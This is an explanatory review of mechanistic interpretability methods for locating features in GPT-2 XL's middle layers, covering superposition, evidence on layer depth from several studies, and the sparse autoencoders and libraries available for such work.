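# Finding interpretable features in the middle layers of language models such as GPT-2 XL

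## What a feature is, and how GPT-2 XL is built

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers in each of its layers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to properties a person would recognise, such as a passage's language or topic. The search for these patterns is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn a neural network's learned weights back into algorithms people can understand. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares this to recovering source code from a compiled program.

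GPT-2 XL is a convenient model to learn on. OpenAI released it in 2019 as the largest of four GPT-2 models, and anyone can download it and inspect everything it computes. It has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards, but it has broadly the same kinds of parts as much larger language models.

### One sentence through the model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown" to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The correct continuation is "Seattle".

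Before the model receives a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to the documentation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The tokenizer sometimes splits a word in the middle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which uses a prompt about the same landmark, shows the name as the four tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The rest of the prompt, "is in downtown", adds three tokens, for a total of seven.

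For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of 1,600 numbers learned in training, and adds a second list of 1,600 numbers that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every layer adds its output. The gpt2-xl configuration file on Hugging Face lists the width of 1,600 and the number of layers, 48.

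Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a position from the positions before it. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) then computes something new from what is at that position. Both add their results to the stream, and Meng and colleagues write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

*h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *a*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + *m*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output, each of them a list of 1,600 numbers. The important sign is the plus. No layer overwrites what earlier layers wrote; to get rid of something, a later layer has to add its negative. So the stream in the middle of the model is literally a sum: the embedding, plus one attention output and one MLP output for each layer so far.

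After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position, here "downtown", and multiplies it with a stored vector for each of the 50,257 tokens, which gives each token a score. (GPT-2 uses the same vectors for the embeddings at the start.) A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Any information the model uses to predict "Seattle" must therefore be in the 1,600 numbers at "downtown" by this point, even though the landmark's name ended three tokens earlier.

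Most software numbers GPT-2 XL's 48 layers from 0 to 47, so the middle third is layers 16 to 31. All 48 have the same design, and any difference between them comes from training.

### What a neuron computes

In this work, a "neuron" is one hidden unit of a layer's MLP, read after its activation function. GPT-2's MLP is by default four times as wide as the residual stream, as *Step 01* of Modular's guide to building the model states. GPT-2 XL therefore has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the same total for its effort to explain every neuron in the model.

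A neuron has two lists of 1,600 weights. Call the first its reading direction, *w*_in, and the second its writing direction, *w*_out. If *r* is the residual stream at some position, then the neuron contributes

*r* → *w*_out · Act(*w*_in · *r*)

(This leaves out a constant that the model adds before the activation function, and a rescaling of *r*.) The dot product *w*_in · *r* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The resulting number measures how well the stream matches the pattern this neuron responds to. The activation function Act then turns that number into the neuron's activation. In GPT-2, Act is GELU, which barely changes large positive inputs and moves negative ones towards zero. An input of 3 gives about 3.0 and an input of −3 gives about −0.004, but negative inputs closer to zero can give outputs as low as about −0.17. The neuron multiplies *w*_out by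 its activation and adds the result to the stream. The MLP's whole output is the sum over its 6,400 neurons.

At 3,200 per neuron, these weights total about 983 million, nearly two-thirds of the model's parameters.

A neuron's reading direction determines which texts activate it, and its writing direction determines what effect it then has. It's easy to study only one of them. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences, and someone who looks only at the texts that activate it could not tell which.

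The formula uses *r* from only one position, so a neuron has access to earlier tokens only through what attention has already copied to that position. At "le", the fourth token, the embedding encodes only a fragment that could end many different words. A neuron there can respond to the Space Needle only if attention, in an earlier layer or in the same layer just before the MLP, has copied over information about "Space" and "Need". Attention can also copy the results of earlier computation. Once the MLPs at "le" have identified a landmark in Seattle, attention in a later layer can copy that result to "downtown".

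Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no neuron can respond to the Space Needle at "Space", because "Need" and "le" come later. Likewise, when someone collects passages on which a neuron was highly active, the words after the active token cannot have caused the activation, even if they seem related to it.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, in whatever form. For example, being about Christmas is a feature of GPT-2 XL only if something in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) tracks whether a passage is about Christmas.

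The definition of a feature is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplies much of the vocabulary here, considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand. This also seems wrong, because it excludes any chemical structure that a protein-folding model has learned but nobody knows about. The paper uses the third, which defines features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

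On the usual view, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. In the residual stream, this is a list of 1,600 numbers, and the dot product of the stream with that list measures how strongly the feature is present. If two features have directions *W*₁ and *W*₂ and are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the stream contains *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron starts by computing a dot product, so it can detect a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, while a more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode.

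This is the linear representation hypothesis. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, says its definition combined the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add up and scale like vectors. He thinks the second claim matters much more. Days of the week, for instance, might need more than one dimension. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that looks like one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones. Each day would still have its own direction, so a search for "Tuesday" could succeed without revealing the larger shape. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) is harsher and calls the hypothesis "at best a useful approximation". That seems fair, since the hypothesis is good enough to organise a search, but a failed search doesn't prove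 that the model lacks the property it was looking for.

Single neurons are also directions, in the space of the 6,400 MLP activations. They are worth examining first because GELU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors aligning features with neurons during training. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating all 1,600 axes and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from the stream and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, rescaling details aside. There is therefore little reason to expect any single number in the stream, such as the 700th, to be meaningful on its own.

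Features often don't line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

### Three features in two dimensions

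Suppose a layer has only two numbers to work with, and three properties are worth representing: the text is French, it is about Christmas, it is computer code. Two directions at right angles would give two of the properties a clean home and leave the third out. The alternative is to point the three directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- French: (0.87, 0.5)
- Christmas: (−0.87, 0.5)
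- code: (0, −1)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. We can read a property back by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction, then setting negative results to zero. This last step is the ReLU function, which is similar to GELU but simpler.

| Present in the text | The two numbers | Reading for French | Reading for Christmas | Reading for code |
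|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5, becomes 0 | −0.5, becomes 0 |
| French and Christmas | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, becomes 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one property present, the scheme works perfectly. The French direction does affect the other two readings, which is called interference, but here the effect is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two properties present, each reads at half strength, so no later layer can distinguish a French Christmas text from one that is faintly French and faintly festive. With all three present, the readings cancel to zero, as if the text had none of the properties.

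Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often properties occur together. If each of the three is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any of them has more than one. If each is present on half of all tokens, again independently, half of all tokens have more than one and the scheme is useless. Features therefore have to be rare, or "sparse" as the literature calls it.

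The same triangle shows where polysemantic neurons come from. If we treat the second of the two numbers as a neuron, its activation is 0.5 on both French text and Christmas text. A researcher who collects the passages that activate it most will therefore find carols mixed with French newspapers, though the two have nothing in common. The neuron responds to both only because its axis happens to lie between two meaningful directions, one for French and one for Christmas.

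Elhage and colleagues showed that training can arrive at such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover it. Two forces decide the outcome. For a network with no ReLU, the error to minimise is roughly

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where *I* is a feature's importance and *W* its direction. The first sum is the cost of features that the network fails to represent, the second the cost of interference. With three features of importance 1, leaving one out costs 1. The triangle has six ordered pairs at 0.25 each and costs 1.5, so it isn't worth having. Now add a ReLU and consider inputs with a single active feature at full strength. Each term of the second sum becomes *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)², with *b* a constant that the network can learn. At *b* = 0 the −0.5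 turns into 0, and the triangle costs nothing.

In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of differing importance with two numbers. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that pointed opposite ways. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31, and a ReLU alone does not remove this overlap. The networks therefore learned a slightly negative *b*, which cuts off small readings.

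Which features interfere depends partly on which ones occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together were at right angles where there was room. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may require cleaner directions. By that reasoning, a neuron for French text is more likely to exist than a neuron for Christmas.

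Real models have far more than two dimensions. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.025, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But small overlaps add up. A hundred active features with random directions would disturb the reading of any one feature by roughly 0.25, so sparsity still matters at this scale. The experiments also used toy networks with invented features, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is a good explanation of polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the toy experiments don't establish that it occurs there.

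### Where the task comes from

In December 2022 Nanda published a long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, graded by difficulty and meant for people new to the field. Problem 9.2 was to look for interesting conceptual neurons in the middle layers of larger models. He graded it A, which meant it would take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks. Problem 9.21 was to look for more abstract neurons, like the ones for Christmas, sadness, teenagers, anime and Pokémon that researchers had reported in a model of images and captions. He graded it B, which meant it was likely to take at least several weeks. Nanda warned that there was a decent chance such features only really occur in much larger language models, in which case the search would fail. He suggested the middle layers of GPT-2 XL for anyone who wanted to try anyway.

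The problems are about finding neurons, which is narrower than finding features, as the triangle showed. GPT-2 XL could represent Christmas along a direction spread over hundreds of neurons, and someone who checked all 102,400 neurons in layers 16 to 31 would then find no Christmas neuron. Nanda knew this, and in the same list he suggests training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations, to check whether a feature is there at all before looking for its neuron. He still preferred to start from neurons, partly because they are easy to begin with and partly because studying them can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for.

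In July 2024 he added a note to the top of the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He singled out its omission of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set, and so can find directions that no single neuron matches.

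## Why the middle layers are a good place to look

The first layers of a language model start from individual tokens, and the last layers prepare a score for every possible next token. The middle layers do neither, so properties such as topic or mood should be easiest to find there. The usual picture is that early layers assemble tokens into words and names, middle layers build abstract properties, and late layers turn these into a prediction.

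The evidence supports this as a tendency. It doesn't support sharp boundaries, and some abstract properties turn up well outside the middle third.

### Neurons at different depths

An early version of this picture comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, an Anthropic paper that Nanda co-wrote a few months before he published his list of problems. The researchers wanted models whose neurons would be easier to understand, so they trained some with a different activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

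SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. GELU acts on each neuron separately, but in SoLU each neuron's output also depends on the other neurons' inputs, because the softmax gives most of its weight to the largest entries. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly change, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to a quarter each. So a feature with its own neuron passes through at nearly full strength, while a feature spread thinly over many neurons is weakened.

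The change made more neurons interpretable, but it helped less in the largest model. The researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most without knowing which model it came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons appeared to have a single explanation, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

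In SoLU models of 16 to 64 layers, researchers found different kinds of neurons at different depths. One early neuron fired on the token "ing" when it completed the word "Trending". Three others fired on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none in English. Late neurons did roughly the reverse, helping to turn words back into tokens. One in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

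The middle layers had neurons for more abstract properties. The best-known example fired on numbers, whether digits or words, if and only if they counted people. In English the noun usually follows the number, and the neuron's activation at "12" can't depend on a later word such as "people". If the description is right, the model must have predicted a count of people from the preceding text, perhaps a report of an accident.

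This part of the paper is only suggestive. Elhage and colleagues call their description of which kinds of neurons appear at which depth "very preliminary", and they don't report how many of each kind they found at each depth. They also say they couldn't find most of these neurons before they had SoLU models. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, so it may not have a single neuron for each of these features.

### Deleting and swapping layers

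Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, took a more systematic approach and included GPT-2 XL. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models mainly on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The central experiment used four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In each test, they either deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers. Deleting a layer means leaving out both its attention output and its MLP output, so that the residual stream passes through unchanged. They then measured how often the altered and intact models had the same most likely next token. They also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when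 they are identical.

The middle layers tolerated being deleted or swapped best, and swapping did less harm than deleting. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy on the most likely next token after these changes. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. The last layers were also sensitive. In some models, swapping the final two was about as harmful as damaging the first, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

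GPT-2 XL can predict well without layer 20 even if that layer has interpretable features, partly because the residual stream is a sum. Deleting one layer directly removes only two of the 96 outputs that the layers add to the stream, and the earlier layers' outputs remain available to later layers.

Neighbouring layers also do overlapping work. Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output before and after swapping adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. In roughly the first half of the model, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. A feature in layer 20 is therefore likely to have traces in layers 19 and 21 too, and deleting layer 20 would not remove it.

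The averages can also hide rare features. Suppose a layer has a feature that matters for one token in a hundred, and deleting the layer spoils all those predictions. This would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, too little to notice in a range of 72 to 95%. Tolerance of deletion is therefore poor evidence that a middle layer contains nothing important, and the same caution applies when removing a single feature changes little.

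### From features to a prediction

Based on these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages, which they call detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

Detokenization joins tokens into words and names. If early layers do this, they should attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they do. Attention becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

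Feature engineering builds properties that depend on context. To look for these, the researchers trained a probe on each layer's activations to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In GPT-2 XL and the other models, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The signal is weak, however. For the five models plotted together, accuracy lies between roughly 52% and 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

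A separate question is whether the model has already begun to turn such properties into a prediction. For this they used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, and puts the residual stream after layer *l* through the model's usual output step:

*p*⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*h*⁽ˡ⁾))

where *W*_U contains the stored token vectors and norm is the final rescaling. The dimensions match because every layer writes to the same stream. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the lens at layer 30 would give the probability of "Seattle" if the model had stopped there.

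Through the early and middle layers, these readings were vague. The researchers measured this by their entropy, which is 0 bits if all the probability is on one token and about 15.6 bits if it is spread evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. From around the midpoint, the entropy fell steadily, and so did the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction. (One sentence in the paper has the divergence low in the early layers, which must be a slip, since it could then hardly fall from the middle onwards.)

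The logit lens detects only what the model has already put in terms of output tokens, so a layer with a vague reading may still contain other information. The probes found most information about word meaning at around the depth where the lens readings had only begun to get clearer. This suggests that the model computes properties like this first and converts them into output-token terms later.

This conversion is called prediction ensembling. The evidence comes from the dot product of a neuron's writing direction with each stored token vector, which gives the neuron's direct effect on that token's score. For what the paper calls a prediction neuron, most of these effects are close to zero and a few are strongly positive. For a suppression neuron, the few strong effects are negative. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and became more common after it. Suppression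 neurons outnumbered them near the end, in the stage called residual sharpening, where the model seems to rule out unlikely tokens. Running a block of five layers twice made the final prediction more certain if the block came from the second half of the model.

Neither kind makes up more than about 3% of any layer's neurons in the GPT-2 models, so these two categories don't describe most late neurons. Still, the stages are a rough guide. The midpoint of GPT-2 XL is layer 24, halfway through the middle third. On this account, layers 16 to 23 are the better place to look for a property such as being about Christmas, and neurons that promote particular next tokens should become more and more common from layer 24 on.

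Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may take a different course. They called the four stages a "framework" in the June 2025 abstract, but a "hypothesis" in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025). "Hypothesis" is the better word because the experiments show different behavior at different depths, but don't show that a model has exactly four stages.

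### How well each layer describes a text

If the middle layers hold the most abstract description of a text, their activations should be useful for tasks other than predicting the next token. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts, using the output of each layer in turn to represent the text. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does; BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

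In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. The last layer is a weak baseline because it has to support next-token prediction rather than represent the text as a whole. Still, the result shows, across models of quite different designs, that representations don't simply keep improving with depth.

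Skean and colleagues connect the advantage to compression. They measured how varied the activations are across the tokens of a single prompt, using an entropy

*S* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared size that lies along the *i*-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen to fit the data. If two tokens have identical activations, everything lies along one direction and *S* is 0. If their activations are equally large and at right angles, the total splits evenly and *S* is log 2, or about 0.69. In Pythia this entropy dropped in the middle layers. The drop was larger in larger models and developed in the course of training.

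They think left-to-right prediction causes the drop in entropy. AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture, had the same dip and was also most accurate in its intermediate layers. Four vision models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer. However, BERT's last layer isn't its best, even though BERT doesn't predict from left to right and its entropy stays fairly level. So compression can't fully explain why middle layers do well, though it may be part of the reason.

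In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that activations become more varied and then less varied as they pass through the model. They measured this by intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary from one text to another. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

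The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within distance *r* of a given point grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ, so a point's 2*k*-th nearest neighbour is typically 2^(1/*d*) times as far away as its *k*-th nearest. This ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. Many such ratios together give an estimate of *d*.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sequences of about 20 words from each of three collections of text and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The intrinsic dimension was around ten or a few tens, although the stream has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

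The peak seems to reflect the processing of language, since it shrank greatly when the researchers shuffled the words and was absent in untrained models. Around the peak, probes for grammatical and semantic properties also improved from poor to fair, as did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments.

The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Skean and colleagues compared tokens within a prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many different passages. If every token in a passage about Christmas picks up the passage's topic and tone, those tokens become more alike, while passages with different topics and tones can become easier to tell apart. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. Researchers also disagree about where semantic processing starts. Cheng and colleagues place it at the early peak, whereas earlier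 work by Valeriani and colleagues, based on a single language model, placed it in the valley after the peak.

Brain recordings offer a more distant comparison. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well its activations predict recordings of people's brain activity. The layer that best predicted the recordings was also where the error in next-token prediction began to drop sharply, although the change was more gradual in Pythia. This fits a shift from abstraction to prediction. But any two curves that rise and then fall over a model's depth will correlate strongly, whatever the reason, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

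All of these studies measure what information a researcher can extract from a layer. A probe or classifier can detect a property that no later layer uses. To learn whether the model relies on that property, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues did this for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, involves three kinds of run:

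1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researcher stores the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. The model reads the sentence again, but with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The model repeats the noisy run, except that the researcher puts back the stored stream at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that place carries information that matters for the answer.

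With seven tokens and 48 layers, the third step has 336 places to try. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject ("le" in this example) recovered up to 8.7 of these points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, just below the middle third.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, in windows of ten neighbouring layers. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Late layers at the final token of the prompt also had a strong effect, unsurprisingly, since the model is about to give its answer there.

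Researchers can change a fact by editing layers far from where tracing locates it, so a tracing result around layer 15 doesn't establish that the fact is stored there or that this is the place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this mostly in GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, by changing the MLP weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a different answer. It compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact at the same layer. For the standard editing task, tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results had some relation to success, but the layer edited was a far better predictor.

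The reply doesn't refute the tracing results, because the two experiments measure different things. Restoring the stream at layer 15 also restores everything that layers 0 to 14 had added at that token. Tracing therefore finds where the information is present and later layers can still use it, but doesn't identify which weights supplied it. An edit only has to outweigh the old answer, and whatever it adds to the stream in one layer carries forward to later layers.

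When looking for features, it matters more whether a layer contains the relevant information, and causal tracing supports looking near the middle of GPT-2 XL. But that evidence covers only recall of facts, such as where a landmark is, which may happen at a different depth from recognising that a text is sad.

### Features outside the middle third

Some abstract features appear as early as the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text.

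Attention makes this possible. An attention head's output is a weighted average over the tokens so far, and the weights come from a softmax, which divides each token's score by a total. The paper argues that for some heads this total hardly changes as long as the kind of text stays the same. The head's output is then close to a sum of fixed contributions from each token, like a tally of the words in the passage. The researchers measured these totals on a single sample text and could then work out from the model's weights which contexts would activate which neurons, including neurons that the sample had not activated.

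Counting words is enough to detect some properties. For example, a passage full of "le", "et" and "dans" is probably French. But word counts aren't enough to determine whether a number counts people, since that depends on how the words fit together. So language and broad topic, which people often mention first, may be the properties that least need a middle layer. The finding also conflicts with Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, a claim that is too strong at least for GPT-2 Small.

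Other properties peak late. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), an overview of research comparing language models with the brain, reports that the match is usually best in middle-to-late layers. It also describes work on multilingual models where representations of different languages grew more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the model, then became less similar.

To make the reported depths easier to compare, the last column below converts them proportionally to GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. This conversion is an assumption for every row except those that include GPT-2 XL.

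| What the researchers measured | Source | Reported depth | Equivalent in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a fact at the end of the subject | Meng and colleagues | best at layer 15 of 48 | 15 |
| High intrinsic dimension, four models | Cheng and colleagues | layers 6 or 7 to 20 of 32 | about 9 to 30 |
| High intrinsic dimension, OPT | Cheng and colleagues | layers 17 to 23 of 32 | about 25 to 35 |
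| Probe for word meaning | Lad and colleagues | peak near the middle | around 24 |
| Usefulness for 32 text tasks | Skean and colleagues | often best near the middle | around 24 |
| Similarity across languages | *Brain-Language Model Alignment* | rises to about three-quarters | around 36 |

Most of these depths overlap with layers 16 to 31 or come close. But the layer where the intrinsic dimension starts to peak varies by about ten layers across five models, four of almost the same size and a fifth with the same number of layers. A search that finds nothing in the middle third of one model is therefore weak evidence about layer 10 or layer 36, and even weaker evidence about another model.

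The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Apart from Anthropic's SoLU models, most of the language models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models that Lad and colleagues tested have the same mid-depth peak for word meaning as GPT-2 XL, so the pattern isn't limited to models from 2019. It is less clear whether it extends to much larger models. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that the neurons in their 64-layer model represented more sophisticated concepts than those in smaller models, and suggested this as one reason why a smaller share of them could be explained in a minute or two.

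## Choosing a model, a layer and a point to read from

To search for features, a researcher chooses which model to study, which layers to look at, and which numbers to read from them. Some other models can be better to start with than GPT-2 XL, because researchers have published much more ready-made material for them.

### Four models to start with

The most useful existing resource is a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE). Many released SAEs come with a short description of the texts that activate each of their units, called latents.

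In late 2026, a newcomer would mainly choose between GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents a large set of SAEs for Gemma 3. Alibaba has two sets for Qwen3, Qwen-Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them.

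| Model | Parameters | Published material | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | several sets of SAEs, and pages for its neurons | runs on a laptop; plenty of earlier results to check against | may be too small for the more abstract features |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | explanations of all 307,200 neurons | fits Nanda's problems exactly | no known public SAE |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs for every layer in five sizes of model | the SAEs' training text isn't public |
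| Qwen3 | 1.7 to 8 billion in the Instruct set | Qwen-Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE | a second model family to compare with Gemma | each set has gaps |

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so its middle third is only layers 4 to 7. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls Joseph Bloom's SAEs the "de-facto reference release" for this model. There is one SAE for each of twelve points in the residual stream, each with 24,576 latents, 32 times the stream's width of 768. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs from OpenAI and Apollo Research on its *GPT2-Small* page, where it added the model's MLP neurons in November 2026.

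No public SAE for GPT-2 XL seems to exist. Neuronpedia, the main website for browsing SAEs, listed 40 models in October 2026, and GPT-2 Small was the only GPT-2 model among them. Anyone looking for directions in GPT-2 XL that match no single neuron will have to train an SAE or use a probe.

For Gemma 3, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer. Each SAE has about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. They cover both the base models, which only continue text, and the versions Google trained further to follow instructions. There are additional SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load them with SAELens, a Python library.

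Qwen-Scope covers every layer but only the residual stream, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 SAEs on the base models. Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers the instruction-following versions and all three reading points, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it has only layers 0 to 8, which are all before the middle third. It's also worth checking that the weights are available before planning a project, because He and colleagues promised them only "in the coming months".

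The 1- or 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is probably the best choice for finding features if they don't have to be neurons. GPT-2 XL is still better for looking specifically for neurons, and GPT-2 Small is better for learning the tools.

### The tools in late 2026

Neuronpedia requires no programming. It has a page for each latent with its top-activating examples, and anyone can search over 50 million latents and other directions by description or by typing in a text. For example, its page for latent 20,231 of Bloom's layer-10 SAE gives two descriptions, each written by a language model. One is "locations or settings indicated by the word 'middle'", and the other is about the phrase "in the middle". The latent raises the scores of the tokens " aisle" and " woods", but also of " ages" and " innings", which aren't places, so the first description looks too narrow. The only way to be sure is to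 read the top-activating examples.

Recording activations from new text requires a library such as TransformerLens, which gives the parts of different models the same names, so code written for one model mostly works on another. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, added TransformerBridge, a new way to load models that supports about 9,000 of them (TransformerLens, 2026). Many older tutorials use its predecessor, HookedTransformer, which still works but will be removed in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

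The main alternative, nnsight, runs the original Hugging Face model directly. According to Dumas (2025), nnsight preserves a model's exact behavior but doesn't standardise the names of its parts, while TransformerLens standardised the names but introduced small numerical differences. His library, *nnterp*, adds standard names to nnsight. With TransformerBridge, TransformerLens now keeps the original weights by default, which makes the two libraries more similar.

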